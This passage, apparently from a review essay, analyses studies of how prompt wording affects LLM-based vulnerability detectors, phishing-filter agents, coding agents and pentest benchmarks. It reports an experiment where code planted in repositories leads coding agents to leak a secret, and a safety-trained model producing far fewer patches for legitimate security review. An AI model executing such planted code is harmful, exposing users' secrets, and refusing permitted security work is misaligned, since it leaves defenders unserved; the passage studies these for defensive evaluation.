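Camarato and colleagues rank the templates by effective F1, which is F1 multiplied by coverage, the share of samples for which a model gave a readable verdict. With the chain-of-thought template, for example, Falcon had an F1 of 0.524 and a coverage of 72.5%, so its effective F1 was 0.380. Averaged over the five models, effective F1 was 0.427 for chain-of-thought, 0.371 for few-shot, 0.361 for zero-shot, 0.254 for the adaptive template and 0.197 for self-consistency.

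Effective F1 penalizes an unanswered vulnerable sample twice, because the abstention lowers both coverage and recall, and lower recall reduces F1. That would be too harsh for a team that sends unanswered code to a human reviewer. Camarato and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not fully model costs and that teams may weigh abstentions differently.

### Missing verdicts and the position of the verdict

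Self-consistency came last because it left an average of 55% of the samples without a verdict, from 39% for Gemma to 76% for Falcon. Camarato and colleagues attribute this to votes that split between SAFE and VULNERABLE, but split votes alone cannot explain it, because five readable votes for two labels always produce a majority. At least one of the five votes must be unreadable for a sample to end up without a verdict. Gemma's result is especially puzzling because self-consistency reuses the adaptive template, and Gemma's answers to that template were readable for every sample when it answered once.

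A second experiment in the same paper, which tested the position of the verdict, raises further doubts. Camarato and colleagues reran all the combinations on 1,232 of the samples. When they asked for the verdict on the first line, as in the main experiment, self-consistency left only about 8% of the samples without a verdict. CodeLlama's F1 with the adaptive template was 0.633, compared with 0.356 in the main experiment. With precision near 0.5, an F1 of 0.633 requires recall above 0.8, so recall did not drop to 0.279 this time.

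Sampling error cannot account for this discrepancy, because with about 600 vulnerable samples, chance would typically move recall by two or three percentage points. The paper does not explain it. It says the main experiment's settings correspond "most closely" to a verdict on the first line with the full parser, which may mean that the software changed between the two experiments.

The 55% abstention rate and CodeLlama's fall in recall therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The broader finding, that templates change results a great deal, is better supported. On the smaller set, Gemma's F1 was 0.144 with the zero-shot template and 0.523 with chain-of-thought, and Mistral's was 0.575 with chain-of-thought and 0.223 with the adaptive template.

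Asking for the verdict on the last line made the results worse on average. Abstentions rose from 9.2% to 32.6%, F1 fell from 0.403 to 0.344, and effective F1 fell from 0.347 to 0.248. With the chain-of-thought template, Mistral's abstentions went from 0.2% to 50%. The limit of 250 tokens per answer may be part of the cause. Some results improved, such as DeepSeek-Coder's effective F1 with the zero-shot template, which rose from 0.080 to 0.346.

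The main experiment also provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the models gave their verdict before the analysis that the chain-of-thought template asked for. That template's higher score mostly reflects how its wording influences the first word of the answer. When the verdict came last, the models could reason first, and chain-of-thought had a higher F1 than zero-shot for four of the five models. However, the paper doesn't report precision for these runs, so the models may just have flagged more code.

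### The prompt as a hidden threshold

Many detectors calculate a score for each sample and flag those above a threshold. Camarato and colleagues argue that changing the prompt template is like moving this threshold. In their results, recall varies widely while precision stays almost constant, so they conclude that the template changes how readily a model answers VULNERABLE without improving its ability to distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. If they are right, a higher F1 after a prompt change often means only that the model flags more samples.

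Lowering a detector's threshold usually reduces precision, though, because the detector was less sure about the samples this adds. In the earlier example, the scanner's correct alarms rose from 60 to 80 and its false alarms from 20 to 40, so precision fell from 0.75 to 0.67. Precision stays the same at every threshold if the scores contain no information about which samples are vulnerable. When half the samples are vulnerable, a program that flags samples at random has a precision of about 0.5 however many it flags, and most of the precision values in *PromptAudit* are close to that.

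The raw counts in the paper confirm this for CodeLlama. With the zero-shot template, it flagged 86% of the vulnerable samples and 89% of the safe ones. With the adaptive template, it flagged 28% and 29%. Across all 25 combinations of model and template, the most that any model's flag rate for vulnerable samples exceeded its rate for safe ones was about 3.5 percentage points, for DeepSeek-Coder with few-shot examples (50% against 46%). Gemma had a higher precision of 0.646 with few-shot examples, but it flagged only 192 of about 3,000 vulnerable samples, along with 105 safe ones.

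For a program that flags a random share q of balanced data, precision is 0.5 and recall is q, so that

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

If q is 0.865, CodeLlama's zero-shot recall, the formula gives an F1 of 0.634, and the model's actual F1 was 0.627. For the adaptive template, the formula gives 0.358, and the actual F1 was 0.356. The F1 scores in this experiment therefore reflect little more than how often each model answered VULNERABLE. A program that flagged every file would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than any of the 25 scores in the main experiment.

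The templates changed how often the models flagged code, so that part of the threshold reading is correct. But the experiment cannot show how a template would affect a detector that can tell vulnerable code from safe code, because none of these models did so to a useful degree. A better detector would often score one answer well above the other, so a prompt that shifted its scores slightly would change fewer verdicts. A prompt might instead improve the detector's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

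Comparing verdicts sample by sample could test whether a template only moves a threshold. If so, the more lenient template should flag every sample that the stricter one flags, plus some others. If the two templates flag largely different samples, a threshold shift alone does not explain the difference. The published totals do not allow this comparison.

The labels may also make the models look less skilled than they are. A fix often changes several files, and not all of them contained the vulnerability. A file can also have other flaws that the fix left in place, and many vulnerabilities can be recognized only by looking at the surrounding program. Camarato and colleagues argue that the same label errors affect every template and so cannot explain the differences between templates, which is reasonable for the large changes in recall. They make no claim about how good the models are in absolute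 terms.

The study tested only one template per strategy, so the results compare five particular prompts, and another chain-of-thought prompt might do better or worse. The main experiment also ran each combination only once, with a fixed seed. Sampling noise is unlikely to move a model's recall by 60 points over 3,000 samples, but it could change the ranking of templates with similar scores.

### Few-shot examples that flip every verdict

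In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) kept the instruction fixed and changed only the labelled examples that came with it. They tried examples chosen at random, examples the model had previously misjudged, and examples that resembled the code being checked. To find similar code, they used a second model to turn each program into a list of numbers, then picked the programs whose numbers were closest. They also combined these methods.

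The next table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, performed on 200 C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset, half of them vulnerable. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| 20 at random | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.304 |
| 20 similar functions | 0.060 | 0.483 | 0.104 |
| 20 earlier mistakes | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

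Without examples in the prompt, the model labeled almost every function safe. When the prompt included its own earlier mistakes, it labeled every function vulnerable. Its accuracy was 50% in both cases, but its F1 rose from almost zero to 0.667, the score of a program that flags every function. A paper that reported only F1 could present this change as a large improvement.

Small changes in how the researchers collected the mistakes reversed the effect. In their standard method, they added each mistake to the prompt before testing the model on the next candidate. With this method, Qwen2.5-Coder and Google's Gemma 3 both flagged every function in a set of C and C++ functions from the SVEN dataset. When the researchers instead tested all candidates with the same 20 random examples and then chose from the mistakes, both models flagged none.

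The labels of the chosen examples are a likely reason. A model that calls everything safe makes mistakes only on vulnerable functions, so examples drawn from its mistakes are all labelled "vulnerable" and may push it towards that answer, while a model that flags everything gets examples with the opposite label. This would also explain why no rule for choosing examples worked for both models. One version of the experiment collected mistakes over five passes. With examples that the model had repeatedly misjudged, recall on PrimeVul was 0.864 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.034 for Gemma 3. Examples that the model had repeatedly judged correctly had the reverse effect, and accuracy stayed near 50% throughout.

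OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study, never gave the same answer for every code sample. Its recall on PrimeVul ranged from 0.490 to 0.750 depending on the examples in the prompt, while its accuracy stayed between 0.535 and 0.575. Hannan and colleagues ran this model only once per setting, so some of the variation may be noise.

Adding similar functions to the prompt as examples did improve judgment on Python code, raising accuracy from 76% to 89% for GPT-5-mini and from 70% to 79% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Changing the threshold for flagging code can also raise accuracy on balanced data, but GPT-5-mini's recall stayed at 0.842 while its precision rose from 0.727 to 0.941, so it raised fewer false alarms without missing more vulnerabilities. The test set had only 76 functions. The Python data also covers just four types of weakness, so a similar example is quite likely to show the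 same type of flaw, which may not be true of a company's own code.

Gemma 3's accuracy on JavaScript rose from 51% to 76% when the prompt included similar examples. But about 72% of the packages in this test were vulnerable, so flagging every package would have achieved about 72% accuracy.

### Vulnerable and patched versions of the same function

A direct way to separate a model's ability to detect vulnerabilities from a tendency to flag code is to show it a vulnerable function and the repaired version, and give credit only if it gets both right. *From Lab to Reality* uses this measure, called patch pair accuracy, on 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The vulnerabilities became public from May 2025 onwards, after the four open-weight models tested were released, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

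Some differences within pairs are tiny. One Linux fix changed `sizeof(rpl)` to `sizeof(*rpl)`, because the original code measured the size of a pointer when it needed the size of the data it points to. A model that relies on a function's general appearance will probably give both versions the same verdict.

The experiment compared a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt with vulnerable and patched examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt, all at temperature 0. The best combination of model and prompt was Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters, with few-shot examples. It found at least one vulnerable function for 46% of the CVE entries but judged both versions of a function correctly in only 5.75% of the pairs. Flagging functions at random with a probability of one half would get 25% of the pairs right. The models did worse than chance, probably because they tended to give both versions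 the same verdict, which random guesses would do only half the time.

F1 was just as low, at 5.36% for the best combination. This figure can't be compared with those in *PromptAudit*, because this test also included the other functions in the affected files, and only about 2% of its 13,326 functions had a known vulnerability. Flagging every function as vulnerable would give an F1 of about 3.9%.

The effect of the prompt depended on both the model and the measure. Few-shot examples helped Mistral-Small on all three measures (F1, the share of CVE entries detected, and pair accuracy) and made the other three models worse. Chain-of-thought raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, counting only its readable answers, but lowered its pair accuracy, so a team that chose its prompt by F1 would have picked the one that was worse at recognising a fix.

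As in *PromptAudit*, the chain-of-thought prompt allowed little reasoning. It listed points to consider but required the answer to be a single JSON object with the label. The researchers had also switched off the built-in reasoning of Qwen3, one of the four models. The two Qwen models also produced the most unreadable answers with this prompt. They may have written out their analysis of the listed points, which the output format did not allow.

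### Recent models on whole web applications

The studies so far gave models one file or function at a time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper at the ARES 2026 conference, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues gave AI agents the complete source code of four plugins for WordPress, a widely used website system. The plugins ranged from 12,000 to 350,000 lines of PHP. Each had one known vulnerability: a path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder), an SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query), a stored cross-site scripting flaw (storing code on the site that runs in other visitors' browsers) or a remote code execution. The study tested three commercial and three open-weight models from the first months of 2026.

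Its five prompts differ in scope and complexity. The "low effort" prompt contains little more than an instruction to find vulnerabilities. The "simple general" prompt gives the agent a role and an instruction to find vulnerabilities from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks. The "simple specific" prompt names the type of vulnerability that the plugin is known to contain. The two "advanced" prompts, one general and one specific, add a longer role description and a four-step analysis.

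Neef and colleagues ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times, which produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings. They counted a run as a success if the report contained the known vulnerability with the right type, location and parameter. The last column of the table is recalculated from their figures without the plugin whose vulnerability no model found.

| Model | Detection rate in the three runs | Overall | Same result in all three runs | Same result, three plugins |
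|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55%, 70%, 65% | 63% | 75% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, 50%, 45% | 48% | 95% | 93% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50%, 35%, 60% | 48% | 75% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45%, 50%, 45% | 47% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35%, 30%, 45% | 37% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 35% | 50% | 33% |

Totals can hide variation between runs. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in exactly 7 of 20 cases in every run, but for half of the combinations of plugin and prompt, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed the same vulnerabilities each time. The plugin whose vulnerability no model found counts as five consistent results for each model, so the percentages fall when it is left out.

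The specific prompts led to better detection than the general ones overall. Claude did best with them, and the simple specific prompt worked best for three of the six models. MiniMax, however, got its best result from the simple general prompt and its worst from the advanced specific one. Complexity made little difference on average, though Qwen 3.5 did better with the advanced prompts and GPT-5.4 with the simple ones.

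The evidence for these preferences of individual models is weak. Each detection rate for one model and one prompt comes from only 12 runs, so one more success raises it by about eight percentage points. Three of those runs were on the plugin that no model solved. The advantage of specific prompts across all six models is more credible.

Naming the type of vulnerability gives the agent part of the answer, however, so the effect is not purely one of wording. Neef and colleagues consider this acceptable because a user could repeat the prompt for each common type. But they only named types that were present in the plugin being tested. A user working through a list would mostly ask about absent types, and the experiment does not show how many false alarms those requests would produce.

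Claude and the Qwen models also reported several times as many findings as Gemini and GPT-5.4, and their reports were longer with the low-effort and simple general prompts than with the specific ones. One of Claude's low-effort reports listed 48 findings. The prompt's wording may have contributed to this. The simple general prompt tells the agent to make sure that a finding is not a false positive and says that finding nothing is acceptable, but the low-effort prompt does neither.

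The specific prompts therefore found more of the known vulnerabilities with fewer reports to check. A lower threshold would have increased both numbers, so it does not explain this result well. Some of the reduction in reports is trivial, since a request for SQL injections should not return other types of flaw. The researchers did not have the capacity to check every finding, so they could not determine whether the agents judged the named type more accurately. In a short summary of the study under the same title, Jungnickel and Neef mention many false positives but give no rate.

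No prompt or model found the cross-site scripting flaw in any of the 90 runs on this plugin, even when the prompt named the flaw. The plugin escapes a visitor's text to make it harmless, but later rearranges the result in a way that makes code injection possible again. In the logs, models that reached this passage noticed the escaping and concluded that the code was safe. The flaw also requires an option that is off by default, so some agents may not have looked closely.

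### Where the studies disagree about the best prompt

The studies conflict most clearly on few-shot examples. In *PromptAudit*, they more than doubled DeepSeek-Coder's recall and lowered Mistral's. In *From Lab to Reality*, they helped a Mistral model and made a DeepSeek model worse. The two studies used different versions of these models, different examples and different code, and the results of Hannan and colleagues suggest that the choice of examples alone could reverse the effect. Advice to use few-shot examples is too vague to help a security team unless it includes the examples and names the exact model.

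Step-by-step prompts did best on average in *PromptAudit* but made little difference in the web study. One possible reason is that five of the six models in the web study were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Another is that *PromptAudit* ranked its templates by a score that tends to be higher when models flag code as vulnerable more often.

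The templates in *PromptAudit* rank differently when scored by the share of vulnerable samples that the models flagged minus the share of safe samples that they flagged. Averaged over the five models, this difference is about 1.6 percentage points for few-shot examples and practically zero for chain-of-thought, the template with the highest effective F1.

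## Experiments that change role, policy and security wording

The instructions for a security tool often contain more than a description of the task. They may give the model the role of a cautious guard or a busy executive's assistant, state that the user has permission to inspect the code, or use attackers' vocabulary. Interpreting a difference in answers under such prompts starts with identifying what changed besides the wording.

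### Rewording, context and policy

A phishing filter should give the same verdict whether its instruction is "Decide whether this email is phishing" or "Is this email phishing?", because the rewording leaves the facts and the goal unchanged. If the deployer adds that the company shares its documents through a certain website, the context changes. The model has a new fact, so a different verdict may be correct. The instruction "When in doubt, block" changes the policy by specifying which mistakes the deployer would rather accept, without adding facts about the email. A policy can also specify which evidence the model should rely on.

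An experiment tests prompt robustness only when it rewords the prompt without changing the instructions. An agent that blocks more mail after the deployer asks for caution is doing what it was asked to do, and the open question is whether it blocks much more than the deployer expected. A useful check is whether a competent human analyst would have a reason to answer differently. An analyst told to be careful would hold back more borderline emails, but an analyst told that the owner of some code had authorised a review would not find a different flaw in it.

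### Email agents with cautious and permissive instructions

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) presents PhishNChips, a benchmark for agents that decide without human help whether to follow the link in an email. It contains 1,000 phishing emails with real malicious links and 1,000 legitimate emails. A language model wrote the text of every email. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts at temperature 0, which gave 220,000 verdicts. Six of the prompts describe ordinary roles, from cautious to permissive. The table shows the results for these six prompts, averaged over the models.

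| System prompt | Main instruction | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | Process the inbox efficiently, separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Trust context | Handle colleagues' routine messages smoothly | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | Avoid being too restrictive | 40% | 36% |
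| Baseline | Decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | Work quickly and don't verify normal business mail excessively | 55% | 26% |

An agent using any of these prompts would make a poor unattended filter. If 10 of 1,000 emails were phishing, an agent with the balanced prompt would stop 7 of the 10 and also block about 297 legitimate messages.

Part of the variation looks like the moving threshold from the template experiments, since the security prompt made agents block more phishing and more legitimate mail. But the efficiency prompt let more phishing through than the baseline and also blocked slightly more legitimate mail, which would have fallen if the prompt had simply made every model more lenient. The "helpful" prompt warns against blocking legitimate requests, yet agents given it blocked more legitimate mail than at baseline.

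The prompt affected some models far more than these averages suggest. With the security prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, missed less than 1% of the phishing but also blocked about 83% of legitimate mail. With the efficiency prompt, it missed 97% of the phishing. Its averages over all six prompts imply that with the five prompts other than the security one, it caught only about a fifth of the phishing and blocked less than 2% of legitimate mail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of the phishing on average, so it cannot have missed more than about 19% with any of the six prompts. However, it also blocked 70% of legitimate mail.

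Litvak gives two accounts of where the 97% comes from. A passage on earlier research attributes failure rates above 97% to "adversarially optimized" prompts, but the results section attributes the figure to the efficiency prompt, which it calls a natural default. The prompt's wording supports the second account. It tells the agent that the boss is busy and that it should not waste time on excessive verification, which a company could easily write with no thought of attackers. None of the ten prompts was designed to make the agent fail. The benchmark does include optimised prompts, but they are meant to improve detection.

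The six ordinary prompts differ in the user message as well as the system prompt. In the "trust context" condition, for example, the user also mentions that the boss is waiting for something important. To separate the two effects, Litvak tested two Gemini models, combining a neutral or security-minded system prompt with a neutral or security-minded user message. The table shows the share of phishing the models caught.

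| Model and system prompt | With a neutral user message | With a security-minded user message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, security-minded | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral | 45.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, security-minded | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On average, the security-minded system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall by 32.0 percentage points, and the security-minded user message raised it by 0.9. Litvak concludes that the system prompt matters much more. However, the user message had large effects that nearly cancelled out in the average. It raised recall by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 under the security-minded one. The comparison covers only recall, so some of the gains may have come from blocking more mail of every kind.

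### Instructions that change which evidence counts

Litvak also wrote prompts with a specific rule. In one, the rule was to base the decision primarily on whether the link leads to a domain consistent with the sender's. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail. The model became much better at telling the two kinds of mail apart, which a moved threshold cannot explain.

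The rule suits this benchmark unusually well because the sender and the link share a domain in 98.4% of its legitimate emails. Real colleagues often send links to outside services for documents or meetings, so Litvak generated another 100 legitimate emails in which the domains differ. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89.

The rule also fails on phishing that passes the domain check. With the domain rule, average recall was 43.1% on the 73 such emails in the benchmark and 84.6% on the other phishing emails. With the baseline prompt, the models caught 81.2% of the same 73 emails, so they recognised these attacks much less often when the prompt gave priority to a mismatched domain, which these emails did not have. Many of the longer explanations for wrong verdicts cite the matching domain as a reason to trust the email.

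Another prompt keeps the rule but lets the agent overrule it if something else looks suspicious. With this prompt, the share of legitimate mail that GPT-4o-mini blocked rose from 3.8% to 8.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from about 3% to 67.6%. A team that changes its model but keeps the prompt may therefore block far more or far less legitimate mail than before.

Litvak also argues that narrow rules can harm models that were already good detectors. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from an average of 94.6% with the six ordinary prompts to 75.4% with the domain rule. But the share of legitimate mail it blocked also fell, from 81.2% to about 3%. Most companies would regard that as a large improvement on this test set, despite the lower recall.

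The tests did not include expensive reasoning models, which Litvak considered unlikely choices for sorting email. The effects may be larger or smaller in those models.

### Security vocabulary in code review

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the wording that defenders share with attackers makes safety-trained models less useful for legitimate security work. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but a defender who asks about exploitability or attacker-controlled input uses some of the same words as someone planning an attack. The researchers compared Google's Gemma 4 31B on vulnerability analysis with a version of the same model modified to remove refusals. They repeated some of the tests with a similar pair of Qwen models.

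The first experiment used three wordings with the same code and required output. The neutral one asked for an ordinary code review, the second added that this was an authorised internal security review, and the third used professional security terms. The table gives the results for the original Gemma model. Line F1 compares the lines the model reported as vulnerable with the labelled ones.

| Result | Neutral review | Authorised review | Security terms |
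|---|---|---|---|
| Correct CWE label | 23.0% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| Line F1 | 5.7% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Usable patches for 59 Java vulnerabilities | 32 | 13 | 8 |
| Patches that passed all tests | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest effect is on patches. "Usable" means only that the answer contained something the software could extract as a patch. The comparison model produced 40 usable patches with the neutral wording and averaged 40 with the two security wordings, so the original model's safety training is a likely cause of its drop under the security wordings. When the prompt included a statement of permission, which a user might add to avoid a refusal, there were fewer than half as many usable patches.

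Refusals explain much less of the change in the labels and lines. The original model gave a usable answer to about 97% of those requests, but the answers were worse, so counting only refusals would not have revealed the decline.

The comparison model was better at repair mainly when the prompt sounded like security work. With neutral wording, the original Gemma produced more usable patches than the comparison model for vulnerabilities in Python (68 against 61, out of 71) and in C and C++ (62 against 54, out of 65).

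### Equal scores and different answers

The second experiment by Li and colleagues separated the effect of permission from that of security vocabulary. It used four levels of security language, from none to several terms for attack tactics and vulnerability patterns, each with and without a sentence authorising the review. The models labelled 397 code samples by type of weakness and reported the vulnerable lines in 300. The researchers then compared each answer with the same model's answer for that sample under neutral wording.

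Without the authorising sentence, the original Gemma changed its weakness label for 111 of the 397 samples (27.96%) at the mildest level of security language and for 132 (33.25%) at the strongest. The comparison model changed its label for about 29% of them at every level, so safety training cannot account for most of these changes.

For the vulnerable lines, Li and colleagues measured how often the model's decision flipped and how much the set of reported lines changed. They chart these results but don't state the rates. The original model flipped its decisions much more often than the comparison model without the authorising sentence, but the gap was smaller with it. The lines reported by both models changed substantially in either case. Sampling is unlikely to explain changes this large, because the researchers ran the experiment at temperature 0 with a fixed seed on their own server and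 repeated runs to check consistency.

As with yes-or-no verdicts, corrections and new errors can cancel out in the score, and a model can also swap one wrong label for another. Suppose it gets 18 of 100 labels right under each of two prompts. Switching to the second prompt might correct 6 wrong labels, make 6 right ones wrong and replace 18 wrong labels with other wrong ones. That would change 30 labels but leave accuracy at 18%. When most labels are wrong, as in this study, many changes have no effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, Gemma's accuracy was nearly the same with the authorised and security wordings, at 17.3% and 17.5%, but these figures don't show whether it gave the same labels.

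The same can happen with line numbers. If the flaw is on line 80, a report that points to line 10 and one that points to line 40 both score zero, but they would send a developer to different parts of the file. A team that has already opened a ticket for one type of weakness might treat the second report as a new problem.

### How users phrase requests to coding agents

A security team can standardise permission and vocabulary, but it has less control over how individual developers write their prompts. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers' phrasing affects the safety of coding agents. Working in an isolated environment, they added harmful code to 20 real software projects. The code would send a planted secret to a server if the agent ran it. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The researchers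 recorded whether the secret got out and whether the agent warned the user.

The researchers wrote each request in a plain version and in three styles derived from prompts people had posted on social media. Attacks succeeded in 24.2% of runs with the plain request, 20.6% with a chatty and vague one, 19.4% with a terse and incomplete one, and 26.2% with a vague one full of typos. The agent gave a warning in 11.8% of runs with the plain request and 8.1% with the one full of typos, but the difference was not statistically significant.

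The effect of phrasing on successful attacks was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the way the researchers chose the styles makes it look stronger than it is. They had sorted the collected prompts into 15 styles, tested them on part of the same benchmark, and kept the three whose results differed most from those of the plain request. Choosing the most extreme results tends to pick up chance differences as well as real ones.

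The terse style also removed information. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for its lower attack rate. In one passage they suggest that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and so discovered the harmful code, and in another that it did less. Their detailed example supports the second explanation, because the agent used 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the harmful code. In that case, the lower rate is not evidence of better judgment or a safer agent, because the agent also did less of the user's work.

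The task mattered far more than the phrasing. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the project's tests and in 8.6% when it was asked to fix a bug, although the test files had been tampered with in both cases. An agent that runs all the tests is likely to execute the harmful code, while one that fixes a bug may never run it. The same tasks remained the most dangerous with GPT-5.5 and with other coding agents, although the overall success rates differed a lot.

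Some runs also included explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. These rules made warnings more frequent but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The agents in this study could act without asking for approval. The same rules might have prevented more attacks if a warning had halted the agent until someone dealt with it.

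### A paraphrase that changed little

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. The benchmark divides penetration testing of web applications into stages, such as gathering possible weaknesses, filtering out those that do not apply, choosing which to try, and writing and correcting an exploit. It has 346 tasks in 12 test environments, and human experts supplied the reference answers. To check whether the results depended on prompt wording, the researchers paraphrased each prompt template once and reran the stages with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max.

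All the scores run from 0 to 1. The largest change was 0.16, when GPT-3.5-Turbo's recall in gathering weaknesses fell from 0.41 to 0.25. Most of the other changes were 0.03 or less, and a few were between 0.05 and 0.07. The paper's main conclusions held with the paraphrases. The models were still weak at choosing the next step and at writing working exploits, and in both tasks Qwen-Max still beat GPT-4o, which beat GPT-3.5-Turbo.

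This result deserves a lot of weight as the most direct evidence about wording, because only this study of the four kept the role, the policy and the facts the same. It suggests that an average score can stay about the same after an ordinary paraphrase, and that not every benchmark result should be treated as an accident of phrasing.

The test used only one paraphrase per template, so it had little chance of hitting on an unlucky wording. The scores are averages over many tasks, so they could hide drift like that in Gemma's labels. Even the largest change, a 0.16 fall in GPT-3.5-Turbo's recall, was partly offset by a rise in precision from 0.32 to 0.39, so the overlap between its list of weaknesses and the experts' list fell by only 0.05. The three models are also old, and newer ones may react differently.

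Yang and colleagues found that models often misinterpreted the range of software versions affected by a weakness when it was written in mathematical symbols, but interpreted it correctly when it was written in words. These mistakes accounted for about half of the errors in the filtering stage. The instruction stayed the same, and only the wording of the data that the model had to judge changed.

### What separates large effects from small ones

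The same benchmark allows a direct comparison between rewording and other changes. Yang and colleagues also tried two prompts in the stage where a model ranks weaknesses by how useful they would be as the next step. One prompt requires step-by-step reasoning, and the other states the correct goal of each step. The scores measure agreement with the experts' ranking.

| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Step-by-step reasoning | Correct goal supplied |
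|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The paraphrase changed every score by 0.02. Supplying the goal changed them by 0.08 to 0.22, because it gave the models part of the experts' solution. The reasoning instruction helped or hurt depending on the model.

The email agents fit this pattern, since their results changed most with instructions about which mistakes to avoid or which evidence to trust. The pattern has exceptions. The security rules for coding agents changed the policy but made little difference to the outcome. Gemma produced far fewer patches when the prompt included a sentence authorising the code review, even though that sentence contained no information about the code. Deployers therefore cannot assume that a sentence they consider irrelevant will have no effect on the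 output.

The effect of wording also depends on the model and the measure. The efficiency prompt made GPT-4o-mini miss nearly all phishing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still caught most of it. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average hides, so the choice of measure may partly explain why Gemma's labels drifted while the scores in *PentestEval* stayed stable.

The studies don't show how much of a policy's effect comes from the policy rather than its wording, because Litvak wrote only one version of each role. The gap of 48 percentage points between the security and efficiency prompts could be partly due to their particular sentences. Testing several paraphrases of each role would separate the two effects. If five versions of the efficiency prompt all let through about half of the phishing, the policy would be responsible. If they ranged from 20% to 80%, a company that chose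 an efficient assistant would need to test its exact prompt to know how much phishing to expect.

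## Experiments that repeat the same run

Several studies sent a tool the same request with the same settings between three and a hundred times to measure how much its answers changed.

### Two temperatures in 2023

One of the first tests was part of SecLLMHolmes, a framework for checking whether language models can recognise vulnerabilities. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) gave models the vulnerable and patched versions of one C program and one Python program, and asked whether the code contained a particular flaw. They used six prompts and ran every combination ten times at the recommended temperature of 0.2 and ten times at 0.

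The paper gives detailed results for five models. At a temperature of 0.2, all five gave mixed verdicts in at least one set of ten runs. At a temperature of 0, Google's codechat-bison, Meta's CodeLlama 34B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never changed their verdict within a set, but Google's chat-bison and OpenAI's GPT-4 still varied.

On the C program, each model had 12 sets of ten runs, one for each combination of prompt and code version. Across the five models, verdicts were mixed in 10 of the 60 sets at temperature 0.2 and in 6 of the 60 at temperature 0. GPT-4 was no more consistent at the lower temperature, with mixed verdicts in 4 of its 12 sets at 0.2 and in 5 at 0. With one prompt, it found the flaw in six of ten runs at 0.2 and in four of ten at 0. Rounding and batching on the provider's servers, described earlier, are a likely cause of the variation at temperature 0.

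The flaw in the C program is easy to overlook. The program replaces certain characters with longer codes and reserves space for four times the maximum input length, but an ampersand becomes five characters. The three models that never varied at temperature 0 each gave the flawed and patched versions the same verdict with any given prompt, so each was right in exactly half of its runs. CodeLlama, for example, flagged both versions every time with five of the prompts and cleared both every time with the sixth.

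Ullah and colleagues also tried a wider range of temperatures on harder programs. On one of them, GPT-3.5 was wrong in all ten runs at temperature 0 and right in eight of ten at temperature 1. With the same change in temperature, chat-bison's right answers fell from ten to four.

These models are now old, and the consistency test used only four pieces of code, so its rates are weak evidence about current tools. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), a later framework for testing models on memory bugs, uses a similar method. Its "deterministic score" also comes from ten runs per input and ignores whether the answers are correct. A model that behaved as CodeLlama did on the C program at temperature 0 would get a perfect score.

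### Narrow intervals in threat intelligence

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured repeatability using 350 real threat intelligence reports averaging about 3,000 words. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on two tasks. In the extraction task, the model read a report and returned the group behind the attack, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities exploited and how the attackers got in. In the generation task, the model received only a group's name and description and had to supply from memory facts such as the group's country, goals and preferred vulnerabilities.

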